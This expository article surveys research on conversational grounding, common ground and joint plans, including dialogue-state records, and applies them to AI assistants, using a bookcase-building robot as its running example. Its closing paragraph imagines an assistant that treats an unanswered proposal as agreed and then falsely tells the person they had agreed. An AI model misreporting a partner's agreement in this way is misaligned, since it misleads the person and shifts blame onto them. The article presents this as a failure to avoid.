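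People also try to reach this standard with little effort. Under an older principle, speakers were supposed to choose words that listeners would understand immediately and easily. But speakers often start a sentence before they know how to finish it, or use a name they are unsure of. Clark and Brennan explain this with the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimise the work they do together, from the start of a contribution until both have accepted it. In one of their examples, a speaker calls a man "Annegra?", with a rising tone and a short pause. The listener says yes, she knows him, and supplies "Allegra". The speaker would have taken longer to find the right name alone.

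The principle also explains why people mostly correct their own mistakes. A speaker can do this mid-sentence, whereas a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns. Splitting a long message into parts can save effort too. One expert, telling a novice how to assemble a pump, described the spout and waited for an "okay" before saying where to put it. If the novice had picked up the wrong part, the rest of the instruction would have made no sense.

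### How two people settle on a name

Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs tested this account in a 1986 experiment that Clark and Brennan rely on as evidence for the principle. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract black figures made from the pieces of a Chinese puzzle, the tangram. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each of the eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

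On the first round, one director described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round this had become "the ice skater". The same thing happened across the experiment:

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and a simple acceptance | 18% | 84% |

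The pairs placed only 2 per cent of the figures wrongly, so the shorter descriptions were good enough. Only eight pairs took part, but the drop was so steep that it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Within each round, directors needed fewer words as the number of unplaced cards fell. If that were the only reason descriptions got shorter, the fall should have been about as steep in every round. But descriptions became 4.6 words shorter with each position in the first round and only 0.4 words shorter in the sixth. Part of this difference arises because an eight-word description can't lose 4.6 words twelve times. Even as a share of the average length, though, the fall roughly halved, from 11 to 5 per cent per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by the sixth round the pairs were relying on names that both had accepted. Earlier work by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer supports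 this. They found that people shortened their descriptions over time only if their listeners could speak in return, which practice alone would not explain.

Susan Brennan and Clark later called such an agreement a conceptual pact, in which partners temporarily agree to see and name a thing in a certain way. In their 1996 experiments, directors who had to tell several shoes apart might call one of them "the loafer". When that shoe was later the only one in the set, they often still called it "the loafer", although "shoe" would have been enough. By Grice's maxim of quantity, "loafer" is more informative than necessary, but it makes sense as a name the two partners had agreed on. Directors were less likely to keep the name with a new partner.

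The change of partner matters because people also repeat words automatically. When Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter telephoned Dutch shopkeepers, the shopkeepers tended to answer "Five o'clock" to "What time does your shop close?" and "At five o'clock" to "At what time does your shop close?" This kind of repetition can happen without a pact. But if it were the only cause of the pacts, directors should have kept using their old names with any partner.

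Researchers still disagree about how much people think about their partners while speaking. In experiments by William Horton and Boaz Keysar, speakers took account of what they shared with their listeners when they had plenty of time, but tended to ignore it when they were in a hurry. Horton and Keysar infer that speakers plan from their own point of view and then, if there is time, correct what doesn't suit the listener. This makes grounding even more important, because the listener's response is a second chance to catch what the speaker missed.

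### Why overhearers understand less

Understanding what someone says seems to take more than decoding their words against background knowledge. Michael Schober and Clark tested this in 1989 with groups of three people who began as strangers with the same background information. One person told another how to arrange 12 complex figures, while a third listened and tried to arrange them too. The addressees arranged the figures more accurately than the overhearers, even when the overhearers had heard every word.

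Schober and Clark's explanation is that addressees, unlike overhearers, can influence what the speaker says. A director stops describing a figure once the addressee has found it. If the addressee sees the ice skater at once, an overhearer who is still choosing between two figures gets no further clue and can't suggest "the one with the big foot" as an easier description. Overhearers may also have paid less attention because nobody depended on them, but giving them a say wouldn't test this, since they would no longer be overhearers. A program that summarises a meeting transcript is in much the same position. It has every word, but the speakers stopped explaining when the people in the room were satisfied.

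### What the medium changes

The signs that people use in grounding depend on where they are talking. Clark and Brennan compare seven media by eight features:

| Feature | What it means | Media that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | partners share the same surroundings | face to face |
| Visibility | they can see each other | face to face, video call |
| Audibility | they communicate by voice | face to face, telephone, video call, answering machine |
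| Cotemporality | a message arrives about when the sender produces it | face to face, telephone, video call, typed chat |
| Simultaneity | both can send and receive at once | face to face, telephone, video call |
| Sequentiality | turns stay in order | face to face, telephone, video call, typed chat |
| Reviewability | the receiver can go back over a message | typed chat, answering machine, email, letter |
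| Revisability | the sender can revise a message in private | email, letter |

When a medium lacks a feature, some kinds of evidence become difficult or impossible to give. In speech, a listener can quickly say "okay" at the moment of understanding, but in typed chat the word arrives late and may interrupt the other person's typing. Pointing at a flower settles which one the speaker means only if both people can see the flower and the hand. Later research treats gesture and gaze as evidence in their own right. A pause that would worry a caller on the telephone goes unnoticed in an email, so writers have time to choose their words. Changing speakers is harder in writing than in speech, so people put more into each turn. A radio reporter gets no feedback and has to imagine the audience and rely on communal common ground.

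Chatting with an AI model resembles the typed chat of 1991, except that users can usually revise a message before sending it. A person who gets lost at step three of a ten-step answer can't signal confusion as easily as by frowning in person. Clark and Brennan's reasoning predicts long answers in such a medium, but long answers delay the point at which a misunderstanding can be noticed. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists overly long replies among the chat-model habits that harm grounding.

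### Grounding as a series of acts

Clark and Schaefer's model describes conversations well after the fact, but a program has to decide what to do next while the conversation is going on. In a 1994 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist David Traum proposed a version that a program could follow. It divides talk into units and gives each unit a state, which changes whenever one of the partners performs a grounding act. There are seven acts:

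| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | opens a new unit | "Could we borrow your car?" |
| Continue | adds to the open unit | "…for the weekend?" |
| Acknowledge | shows understanding | "Uh-huh", or a fitting answer |
| Repair | corrects or clarifies the unit | "Sorry, the van." |
| Request repair | asks the partner to correct or clarify it | "Which car?" |
| Request acknowledgement | asks the partner for a sign of understanding | "Got that?" |
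| Cancel | abandons the unit | "Never mind." |

The person who opens a unit is its initiator, and the other person is the responder. Apart from the start, when nobody has said anything, a unit can be in one of six states:

| State | What the unit needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | an acknowledgement from the responder |
| 2 | a repair from the initiator, because the responder has asked for one |
| 3 | an acknowledgement from the initiator, because the responder has made a repair |
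| 4 | a repair from the responder, because the initiator has asked for one |
| Grounded | nothing, though a later repair can reopen it |
| Dead | nothing, because somebody has cancelled it |

When Roger asks whether Nina and her husband have a car, he initiates a unit, which enters state 1. Nina's "Have a car?" requests a repair and moves the unit to state 2. Roger's "yeah" makes a small repair by confirming her reading of the question, which returns the unit to state 1. Her "no" acknowledges the question, which is now grounded. The same word also initiates a second unit, her answer, which stays in state 1 until Roger shows that he has understood it.

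A program that keeps such a record can track which responses are due and from whom. If its own instruction has been in state 1 for a while, it can ask the user to confirm. If the user has asked "Which valve?", it should not go on to the next step. The model also ends the regress more simply than Clark and Schaefer's does, because an acknowledgement needs no acknowledgement in return. But it treats a mumbled "mm" and a careful repetition alike. Later models add degrees of grounding to distinguish them. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (2026), a course at ESSLLI, a European summer school on logic and language, covers both kinds of model.

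A remark is grounded in this sense when it has been understood, even if it has not been agreed to. If Roger says that electric cars are cheaper to run and Nina says "I see", they have established what he claims, but she may think it is false. A program that stores the claim as accepted by both could be recording a shared belief that Nina doesn't hold. Traum's later work separates acknowledging a remark from accepting it, and a record of the conversation needs the same distinction.

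### Should a partner ask or act?

Nina could have guessed what Roger meant and answered at once. Whether a partner should ask depends on how likely the guess is to be right and what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the partner's reading is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and *c* the cost of asking. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, since the loss occurs only when the reading is wrong. If the answer to a question would settle the matter, asking costs *c*. So the partner should ask when

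(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to move the meeting with Sam, and there are two Sams in the calendar. The assistant is 80 per cent sure which one the user means, and asking would take one minute of the user's time. If moving the wrong meeting would take ten minutes to put right, acting at once would lose the user an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, which is more than the minute needed to ask, so the assistant should ask. If the mistake would take only three minutes to put right, the average loss would be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes, and the assistant should act without asking.

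The assistant should ask whenever *p*, the probability that it has understood correctly, is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the time a question takes and *L* is the time a mistake would lose. This is one way to put a number on "well enough for current purposes". If a question takes one minute, the assistant needs to be about 67 per cent sure before it acts when a mistake would lose three minutes, 90 per cent sure when it would lose ten, and 99.9 per cent sure when it would lose two working days (about 1,000 minutes).

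Instead of asking or acting silently, a system can often act and say how it has understood the request: "Moving Thursday's meeting with Sam Okafor." This is a demonstration in Clark and Schaefer's sense. Suppose the user takes six seconds (0.1 minutes) to read the message and notices three out of four mistakes in time to stop them with almost no time lost. If the chance of a mistake is 0.2 and each missed mistake wastes ten minutes, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6 minutes, which is less than for either alternative. These figures are invented, and the advantage disappears if users don't read the message or the action takes effect before they can object.

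Researchers on dialogue systems have used this kind of reasoning for decades. The system in Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz's *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2000) weighed its uncertainty about what the user had said and meant, then chose the move with the highest expected benefit, which could be to ask a question. The rule above is a simple case with two moves. In 2007, Gabriel Skantze worked on estimating the costs and confidence thresholds from dialogue data. These estimates matter because *c* is more than the time it takes to read a question. A fifth question in a row probably irritates people more than the first, and a system that counts only its own effort will leave too much of the work to the user.

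The rule also depends on *p* being accurate. Suppose a system reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time. If a question takes one minute and a wrong guess loses ten, acting appears to lose half a minute on average but actually loses three, so the system acts when it should ask. Asking more often would not solve this, because the system cannot identify which of its confident readings are wrong. Stating its reading aloud helps, since the user knows which Sam they meant and can catch a mistake that the system would not detect.

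## What must be recorded about the conversation?

When an assistant asks "Which Sam?" and the user answers "Okafor", the answer makes sense only if both are still keeping track of the question. The question is part of the discourse context, the state of the conversation so far. Each utterance relies on this state and changes it.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared the state of a conversation to the score in baseball. He described that score as seven numbers: each team's runs, the inning, which half of the inning it is, and the current strikes, balls and outs. Each play changes the numbers according to rules, and the numbers determine which plays are correct next. The score of a conversation includes things like the statements that both partners take for granted, and its rules are looser.

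### The situations still open

The best-known part of the score comes from Stalnaker's model of common ground. His "context set" is the set of situations compatible with everything the partners accept. Suppose a person is building a bookcase with a robot assistant that has a camera, and there are 40 mm and 60 mm screws on the table. If, for simplicity, the possible situations differ only in what the person wants next (the 40 mm screws, the 60 mm screws or something else) and whether the person has drilled the holes, there are 3 × 2 = 6 of them.

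If the person says "I've drilled the holes" and the assistant accepts this, the three situations with undrilled holes are ruled out. In general, if *C* is the context set and *P* is the set of situations in which a statement is true, accepting the statement replaces *C* with *C* ∩ *P*, the situations in both sets.

Stalnaker added that an assertion should be true in some of the remaining situations but not all of them. It adds nothing if it is true in all of them, and if it is true in none, it contradicts something the partners already accept, so they have to give something up before they can add it. An assertion is a proposal to shrink the set of situations, and the set shrinks only if nobody objects.

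Statements that could not have been false are a puzzle for this model. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus. Venus could not have been a different planet from itself, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" seems to rule nothing out, yet people can learn something from it. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker answers that someone who doesn't know the fact leaves open situations in which the names belong to different bodies, and the statement excludes those. Situations can therefore differ in what words refer to. If the assistant is unsure which screws the person calls "the long ones", it has to distinguish situations by what the person means.

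The context set doesn't record the history of the conversation. Accepting *P* and then *Q* leaves the same situations in the set as accepting *Q* and then *P*. Asking a question rules nothing out, so it leaves the set unchanged. A partner who stored only the set would not know what anyone had just asked or mentioned.

### What a remark takes for granted

Once the partners have accepted an assertion, they can presuppose it, or take it for granted, in later remarks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* explains. But speakers also presuppose things that nobody has asserted. In one of Lewis's examples, "All Fred's children are asleep" presupposes that Fred has children. A listener who didn't know this will usually assume it, so it would be odd to add "and Fred has children", although the two statements sound fine in the opposite order.

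Under what Lewis called the rule of accommodation, if a remark needs a presupposition that is missing, the presupposition "springs into existence", within limits, unless somebody objects. Baseball has no such rule, so a batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, does not change the count to four.

Accommodation saves explanation, but it can also easily create false common ground. If a person asks "Is the glue on the back panel dry yet?" when nobody has used any glue, and the assistant replies "Give it ten more minutes", both may go on as if there were glue. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of how language models handle loaded political questions, argues that models should not silently accommodate false presuppositions, because misinformation can enter the common ground that way. Since silence is weak evidence of acceptance, it would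 help if a system recorded which facts its partner had explicitly accepted and which the partner had only not objected to.

Accommodation also affects how precisely people speak. "France is hexagonal" is true enough in many conversations, but not after someone has pointed out how Italy differs from a boot. Lewis noticed that the standard of precision is easier to raise than to lower. The person and the assistant need the same standard when one of them calls a shelf level. Lewis also counted the partners' plan as part of the score.

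### Questions under discussion

In a theory first set out in 1996, the linguist Craige Roberts described conversation as an attempt to answer questions. The question under discussion is the one the partners are currently trying to answer. They may need to answer a smaller question first, so the open questions form a stack, with the newest on top. Someone who asks how to fix the shelves may then have to ask which screws to use, and then whether there are any left. Once the partners have answered the top question, they return to the one below.

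The stack of questions makes Grice's maxim of relation more exact, because a remark is relevant if it helps to answer the question on top. It also explains how fragments get their meaning. Depending on the question, "The 60s" can mean that someone should use the 60 mm screws or that those screws have run out. *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (Schlangen, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks whether John is coming to the party and hears "No, he's busy." The listener has to take "no" as the answer and "he's busy" as the reason.

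In the British recordings that Clark and Schaefer studied, one listener asked for a student's name, got no answer and let the question drop. A program that stores open questions on a stack and removes them only when somebody answers them would keep this one open indefinitely, so it also needs a way to tell when the partners have abandoned a question.

### The things mentioned so far

The meaning of a word like "it" depends on what has been mentioned in the conversation, not only on the facts. The linguist Barbara Partee illustrated this with ten dropped marbles. If someone says they found all of them except one, they can continue, "It's probably under the sofa." If they say they found only nine, the same continuation sounds wrong, although the facts are the same, because they haven't mentioned the missing marble and the listener has to infer it. In the early 1980s, Hans Kamp and Irene Heim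 separately developed theories in which listeners keep a record of the things a conversation introduces. Heim compared this record to a file of cards, in which "a cat" opens a new card and "the cat" or "it" refers back to an existing one.

Lewis proposed that when several things fit a description, "the" picks out the most salient one, meaning the most prominent at that moment. In his example, a cat called Bruce is dashing about the room, so "the cat" means Bruce. Lewis then talks about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, until "the cat" means Albert. If he now says "The cat is going to pounce on you!", he must mean Bruce, because Albert is too far away to pounce. The remark itself makes Bruce the more salient cat again, which is another case of accommodation, though Lewis admits that such switches are confusing.

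To interpret "the long ones", a dialogue partner must have a record of the noun that "ones" replaces, here "screws", and of the set being compared. Among 40 mm and 60 mm screws, the 60s are the long ones, but beside a pile of 16 mm screws the 40s would be long too. A clarifying question can establish the options. *Conversational Grounding in LLMs* (Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the blue mug on the counter, and the system, seeing two, asks whether the user means the striped one or the plain round one. The user can then answer "the round one", even if there are other round things in the room.

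Partners can also store the result of such an exchange. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) represents common ground as a separate list for each pair of partners, containing agreements such as "when I say this, I mean that object". These agreements are the conceptual pacts that Brennan and Clark described. The program works only from recordings, so it cannot ask which object a speaker means.

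### What each speaker is committed to

A commitment is a claim or promise that a speaker has made publicly and can be held to, whatever they privately believe. If the person says the wall is brick and the assistant says it is plasterboard, neither claim is common ground, but each can ask the other to defend theirs. A record of only the accepted facts would omit this disagreement.

In 2010, the linguist Donka Farkas and the computer scientist Kim Bruce gave each speaker a separate list of commitments and added a "table" for issues not yet settled. An assertion goes onto the speaker's list and onto the table, and it joins the common ground only when the other partner accepts it. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), which measures how well speakers advance their own goals, counts what a remark implies in context as well as what its words mean. By that standard, Grice's passer-by, who says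 only that there is a garage, is also committed to its being open.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a program that keeps a list of the claims each side in a debate has made or conceded. When a side makes a claim or gives a reason for one, the program adds it to that side's list. Conceding adds the opponent's claim to the speaker's list, and retracting removes a claim from it. A side that concedes the opponent's opening claim loses. Before the program adds a claim, a language model checks whether the list already contains something similar. This check could go wrong, because "use the 40 mm screws" and "use the 60 mm screws" are similar sentences that give conflicting advice.

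### A record that a program can update

Researchers have built dialogue systems around a record of this kind, which they call an information state. Larsson and Traum, in *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit* (2000), describe what such a system needs: the information to store, a format for it, a set of moves such as asking and answering, rules by which each move changes the record, and a strategy for choosing which rule to apply. Their example record has a private part, with the system's own beliefs and an agenda of things to do. The shared part holds accepted statements, the stack of questions under discussion and the latest move. A travel system with this record would work as follows:

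1. The top item on the agenda is to find out the destination, so a rule selects a question and the system asks "Where do you want to go?"
2. A second rule removes the item from the agenda and puts the question on the stack.
3. The user says "Malvern". A third rule checks that this could answer the top question, removes the question and adds the user's destination to the shared statements.

Simpler systems follow a fixed script, in which each point in the dialogue allows certain next moves. The script represents an open question only implicitly, as a position in the dialogue. An information state stores the question explicitly, so a rule can still use it after the user changes the subject and comes back.

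In step 3, the example system immediately treats the destination as shared, although the user can't yet tell whether it heard "Malvern" correctly. Schlangen praises a 2003 version by Traum and Larsson for combining this kind of record with grounding and a model of the partner. He thinks their dependence on hand-built formats limited these systems, and that newer methods might overcome this.

In the bookcase exchange, suppose the person has just used up a box of 16 mm screws, so "the long screws" could mean any longer than those. The person probably means the 60s, but a screw that is too long could come out through the front of a shelf, so the assistant asks. In this table, a statement counts as accepted only when the other partner has shown that they understood it and has not objected.

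| Turn | Open questions, newest first | Candidates for "the long screws" | Newly accepted facts | Commitments | Situations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | none | none | both kinds of screw are on the table | none | 6 |
| Person: "Pass me the long screws." | Which screws? | 60 mm, 40 mm | none | person: wants the long screws | 6 |
| Assistant: "The 60-millimetre ones?" | The 60s? Which screws? | 60 mm, 40 mm | the person wants one of the two kinds | person: wants the long screws | 4 |
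| Person: "Yes." | both, until the assistant shows it has heard the answer | 60 mm | none | person: wants the 60 mm screws | 4 |
| Assistant: "OK" (reaches for them) | none | 60 mm | the person wants the 60 mm screws, which are "the long screws" | person: wants the 60 mm screws; assistant: will pass them | 2 |

The assistant's question shows that the assistant has understood what kind of thing the person wants, which removes the two situations where the person wants something else. Its "OK" then removes the two where the person wants the 40s. The last two situations differ only in whether the person has drilled the holes, which nobody has mentioned. Under Larsson and Traum's simpler rule, only two situations would remain as soon as the person said "Yes". The stricter rule is safer when the assistant might mishear.

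### Slots and transcripts

Many practical systems use a much smaller record. In dialogue state tracking, a program stores the user's current request as slots and values. According to *Lost with a Map* (2026), the standard datasets record the domain, such as restaurants, sometimes the service the user wants, the constraints with their exact values, and any information the user has asked for. If a user books a table for four and then says "Actually, make it five", the program replaces four with five.

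This works well for bookings, where little matters beyond the user's current wishes. For the bookcase, the record might be "action: pass; item: screws; length: 60 mm". It would not show that the assistant had agreed to pass them, or that the 40s had been a possibility. If the person then said "Now the other ones", nothing in the record would indicate what "other" meant.

A raw transcript contains every word, but it doesn't mark which statements the partners accepted, rejected or left pending. In this exchange, it also wouldn't show what "the other ones" refers to, because nobody mentioned the 40s aloud. A model with the transcript and the camera image could work this out, but it would have to do so again each time it needed the answer. Old information can also interfere. *Lost with a Map* notes that when a model writes search queries straight from the conversation, a value that the user has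 replaced may still be represented inside the model at the point where it first came up.

An experiment in *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) suggests that marking the status of each item helps models avoid repeating proposals that have been ruled out. Three models repeatedly chose changes to a piece of software from a fixed catalogue, and earlier rounds had already ruled some changes out. The models proposed a ruled-out change 30 per cent of the time when given the usual history, and 51 per cent of the time without it. Adding an unexplained list of the ruled-out changes to the history made little difference. When the list stated that each change was already in use or that a test had rejected it, the rate fell to 9 per cent, and with an instruction not to propose them it fell to 3 per cent. The models were reading a log of tests, so this is only indirect evidence about conversation, but a user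 who has already turned down a suggestion twice will probably notice if a system makes it again.

### Reading common ground from a transcript

A program could fill in the missing marks if it could tell from the words what each speaker believed. Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Common Ground*, tested this on four recorded conversations between close friends or relatives. Annotators broke each utterance into simple statements and marked whether each speaker certainly believed the statement, possibly believed it, certainly disbelieved it or expressed no belief. They then marked whether the statement had just joined the common ground, was already in it or had been rejected. They did this separately for each speaker because two people can have different ideas of what they share.

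In one exchange, A asks whether B has been "leading the life of Reilly", an idiom for living in comfort, and B says "No. Not really." A had thought this was possible and now believes it is certainly false. Both of them reject the idea that B has been living in comfort, and its opposite becomes part of their common ground. Annotators had to read ahead to mark what B believed when A asked the question. A system taking part in the conversation can't read ahead, so its task is harder. The annotators agreed fairly well, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

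Markowska and colleagues trained FLAN-T5, a language model from 2022, on three of the conversations and tested it on the fourth. It chose the right common-ground label 92 per cent of the time when it also received the annotators' labels for what each speaker believed, and at best 79 per cent of the time without them. Based on the study's counts, a program that always answered "just joined" would also have scored about 79 per cent.

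The model did worst on rejected statements. The study scored each label from 0 to 100, combining the share of cases with that label that the model found with the share of its choices that were correct. For rejected statements, the score was 99.5 with the annotators' belief labels and at most 27 without them. A statement that one speaker certainly disbelieves almost always counts as rejected, so the belief labels nearly determine the answer, and the hard part is working out the beliefs.

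Larger models did only somewhat better than chance on a related test. Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, turned the same four conversations into 7,374 yes-or-no questions. Some ask what one speaker believes, some what A believes that B believes, and some go one level further. The results for the test conversation were:

| Who answered | Correct answers |
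|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.0% |
| GPT-4 | 63.4% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on the other three conversations | 64.0% |
| A system with an explicit record of beliefs | 71.0% |
| Two graduate students, on a sample of 60 questions | 80.0% |

The system with the explicit record used FLAN-T5 to predict each speaker's beliefs, then applied fixed rules to work out the common ground and answer the questions. Soubki and colleagues conclude that systems need to represent beliefs explicitly. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers had used the same rules to derive the correct answers from the annotations, while GPT-4 had to infer them. The human score is also uncertain by about ten points either way because the sample was so small. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4.

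Mistral's results show why one accuracy figure is not enough. Training raised its accuracy only from 60.6 to 64.0 per cent, but the share of statements for which it answered every question correctly rose from 20 to 61 per cent. Before training, the model often got one question about a statement right and another wrong, so its answers did not form a usable record of what the speakers believed.

Elizabeth and colleagues point out that errors in extracting statements and beliefs carry over into the predicted common ground. They also note that such tests compare a program with the one path a conversation took, so they don't measure whether the program could recover from a mistake. An assistant that takes part in the conversation can do so by asking about a doubtful entry, as the robot did with the screws.

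## What must be recorded about the joint task?

When the assistant said "OK" and reached for the 60 mm screws, it took on a small job within a larger one. The person wants the screws only to build a bookcase. A record of the conversation shows what the assistant promised to pass. To help with the next step, the assistant also needs a record of the goal and of how the two of them are pursuing it.

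### When is a goal joint?

Suppose two neighbours each want to replace the fallen fence between their gardens but never discuss it. They have the same goal, but not a joint one. They may both buy fence panels, and even if each knows what the other wants, neither can count on the other's help or expect to be told if the other loses interest.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) distinguishes drivers in a convoy, who are acting together, from drivers in ordinary traffic, who only coordinate by following signs and rules. For example, Maggy might lead Ken home from a party, each in their own car, until he recognises the way. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does.

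That is still not enough to hold the convoy together. If Maggy realises she doesn't know where Ken lives, she has to give up leading him, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding off. If Ken recognises a street, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling her. The convoy can also break up because one driver wrongly believes that something like this has happened to the other. If Maggy takes an odd turning, Ken may conclude that she is lost and make other plans. If Ken stops with engine trouble, Maggy may conclude that he now knows the way and drive on. Ken may even be afraid to stop because he expects her to think so.

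A pair's commitment to a goal doesn't work like one person's. A person committed to a goal keeps it until they believe that it has been met or never can be, so by analogy a pair would keep its goal until they mutually believe this. But if Maggy alone discovers that the goal she shares with Ken is impossible, she can't go on pursuing it, although the pair's goal is supposed to last until Ken knows too. Letting the goal lapse as soon as the two stop being sure of each other would also fail, because any doubt would then dissolve the agreement.

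Levesque and colleagues solve this by asking slightly less of each partner. At the start, the partners mutually believe that the goal is not yet met and that both want it. From then on, it remains common ground that each of them is in one of three states:

1. they do not believe that the goal has been met, and they want it to be;
2. they believe that it has been met, and they want both partners to know this;
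3. they believe that it can never be met, and they want both partners to know this.

The joint commitment lasts until the partners mutually believe that the goal is met, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it has gone. So a partner who privately learns that the goal is met or impossible stops pursuing it but must still tell the other. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe how this extra effort lets people share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. If Ken stops, Maggy can assume that he still needs her, because he would have signalled if he knew the way.

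The same duty applies to the bookcase. If the assistant sees that the box contains four shelves instead of five, it should tell the person, not just stop passing parts or quietly build something smaller. The theory simplifies this by assuming that partners can always reach each other and that nobody who has judged a goal impossible changes their mind. But the fifth shelf may be under the packaging, so the assistant should say only that it can't find it. Levesque and colleagues also allow partners to agree on an expiry date. Ken and Maggy could have used one at the museum: "If I'm not there by half past twelve, go in without me."

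### Agreeing on a plan

Two partners with a joint goal can still get in each other's way. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, describe what else they need, in a theory known as SharedPlans. Partners have a collaborative plan when:

- they mutually believe that they will follow a certain recipe, meaning a set of steps, which may be incomplete;
- each of them intends that the whole task be done, and that the others succeed in their steps;
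- each step has a plan of its own, which may belong to one partner or to several.

In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate will make the starter, Dan the lasagne, and both of them the dessert. Dan doesn't need to know how Kate makes the starter, but they can't use the same pan at once, so each has to look out for conflicts like this and mention them. Both have to know the details of the dessert.

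Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Dan intends to make the lasagne, which commits him to working out how. He only intends that Kate's starter succeed, so he doesn't have to plan it, but he must not take the pan she needs, and he may help her. An earlier version of the theory, by Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner, did not properly account for this commitment to a partner's success.

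Plans usually start out incomplete. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs before she has a recipe for them, and someone who buys an unassembled bicycle may know only that the instructions are in the box. A plan can also become less complete, as when Dan turns out to be unable to do his part. So a system that stores a plan needs a way to mark a step as undecided. If every field must have a value, it will fill the gaps with guesses that look like decisions.

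Both theories describe a team through what each member believes and wants, and neither requires a group mind. An assistant could therefore, in principle, represent a joint plan as a set of entries about itself and its partner. Grosz and Kraus meant their theory as a specification for designing agents and did not claim that it fully describes how people collaborate.

### What teamwork asks of a machine

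Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, approached the subject through cases such as relay races, traffic and football coaching, and then applied what they found to automation. They argue that joint activity rests on a usually unspoken agreement, the Basic Compact. Partners accept some cost to their own immediate goals, repair common ground when it fails, and warn the others before dropping out. To work together well, they must also meet three requirements:

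- Interpredictability: each can foresee roughly what the other will do and when. The person can free a hand if it is clear when the next board is coming.
- Common ground: they share enough knowledge to communicate briefly and repair misunderstandings.
- Directability: each can change what the other is doing. If the person says "wait", the assistant stops.

Meeting these requirements takes effort, which a machine can easily leave to its user. Klein and colleagues compare automation to a five-year-old who helps with the dishes. The adult may have at least as much work as before, because they now have to supervise the child.

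They also describe a breakdown they met repeatedly. One partner wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't realise they need to know it, so they don't ask, and the first partner takes the lack of a question as confirmation. This happened on a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead, arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control, and turned to about 30 other planes. The next control centre put the flight back on its original route, and the captain agreed, assuming that the centre knew about the storms. The plane was trapped behind them and circled until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through the storms to land. The next centre had changed the plan without understanding the reason for it. A short note of that reason, stored with the route, would probably have helped.

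### A record of the task

These theories suggest six things for the assistant to store. In this example, the person believes that the frame of the bookcase is finished.

| What to store | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The goal | a finished bookcase, to which both are committed |
| The plan | build the frame, then add the shelves and the back panel, in an order still undecided |
| Who is responsible for each step | the person does the screwing; the assistant passes parts and checks them against the instructions |
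| What is done | the camera image shows five of the six frame screws in place |
| What each partner believes is done | assistant: five screws; person: probably all six |
| Proposals and their status | "frame first": proposed by the person, accepted by the assistant; "back panel last": proposed by the assistant, no answer |

The assistant infers what has been done from a camera image, which could mislead it if the person's arm is in the way, so it should store the evidence along with the conclusion. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) proposes that a machine keep three views of a situation: its own, its partner's likely view, and what it believes they share. Here the assistant's view and the person's likely view differ by one screw, and the assistant should mention this before the person stands the frame up.

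Wray and colleagues also recommend storing who said something along with what they said. In their example, an operator monitoring an airspace tells an AI agent that an unidentified aircraft is not hostile, and the agent records both the claim and its source. If the person says "All the screws are in", the assistant can store this as the person's claim, alongside its own count of the screws.

### A proposal without an answer

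The table's last entry comes from the assistant's proposal, "Let's fit the back panel last." The person was tightening a screw and carried on without answering. Perhaps they didn't hear, were thinking about it, agreed and saw no need to say so, or disagreed but were busy. By the rule used for the screws, a partner has accepted something only if they have shown that they understood it and have not objected, so the proposal is still pending.

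A relevant next step is good evidence that the person understood, but here carrying on is no evidence that they accepted the assistant's plan. They might prefer to attach the panel straight after the frame, because the panel keeps the frame square. Both plans begin with the frame, so they would be tightening the same screw either way. Only the next step can distinguish the plans. Reaching for a shelf would suggest that they are following the assistant's plan, and reaching for the panel would suggest that they are not.

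Now suppose the assistant records the proposal as agreed, moves the panel out of the way and hands over the first shelf. The person, who never heard the proposal, assumes the assistant is following the instructions and fits all the shelves into a slightly crooked frame. The panel then doesn't fit, and the shelves have to come out again. If the person complains, the assistant may answer that they had agreed to do the panel last, which is false and sounds like an accusation.

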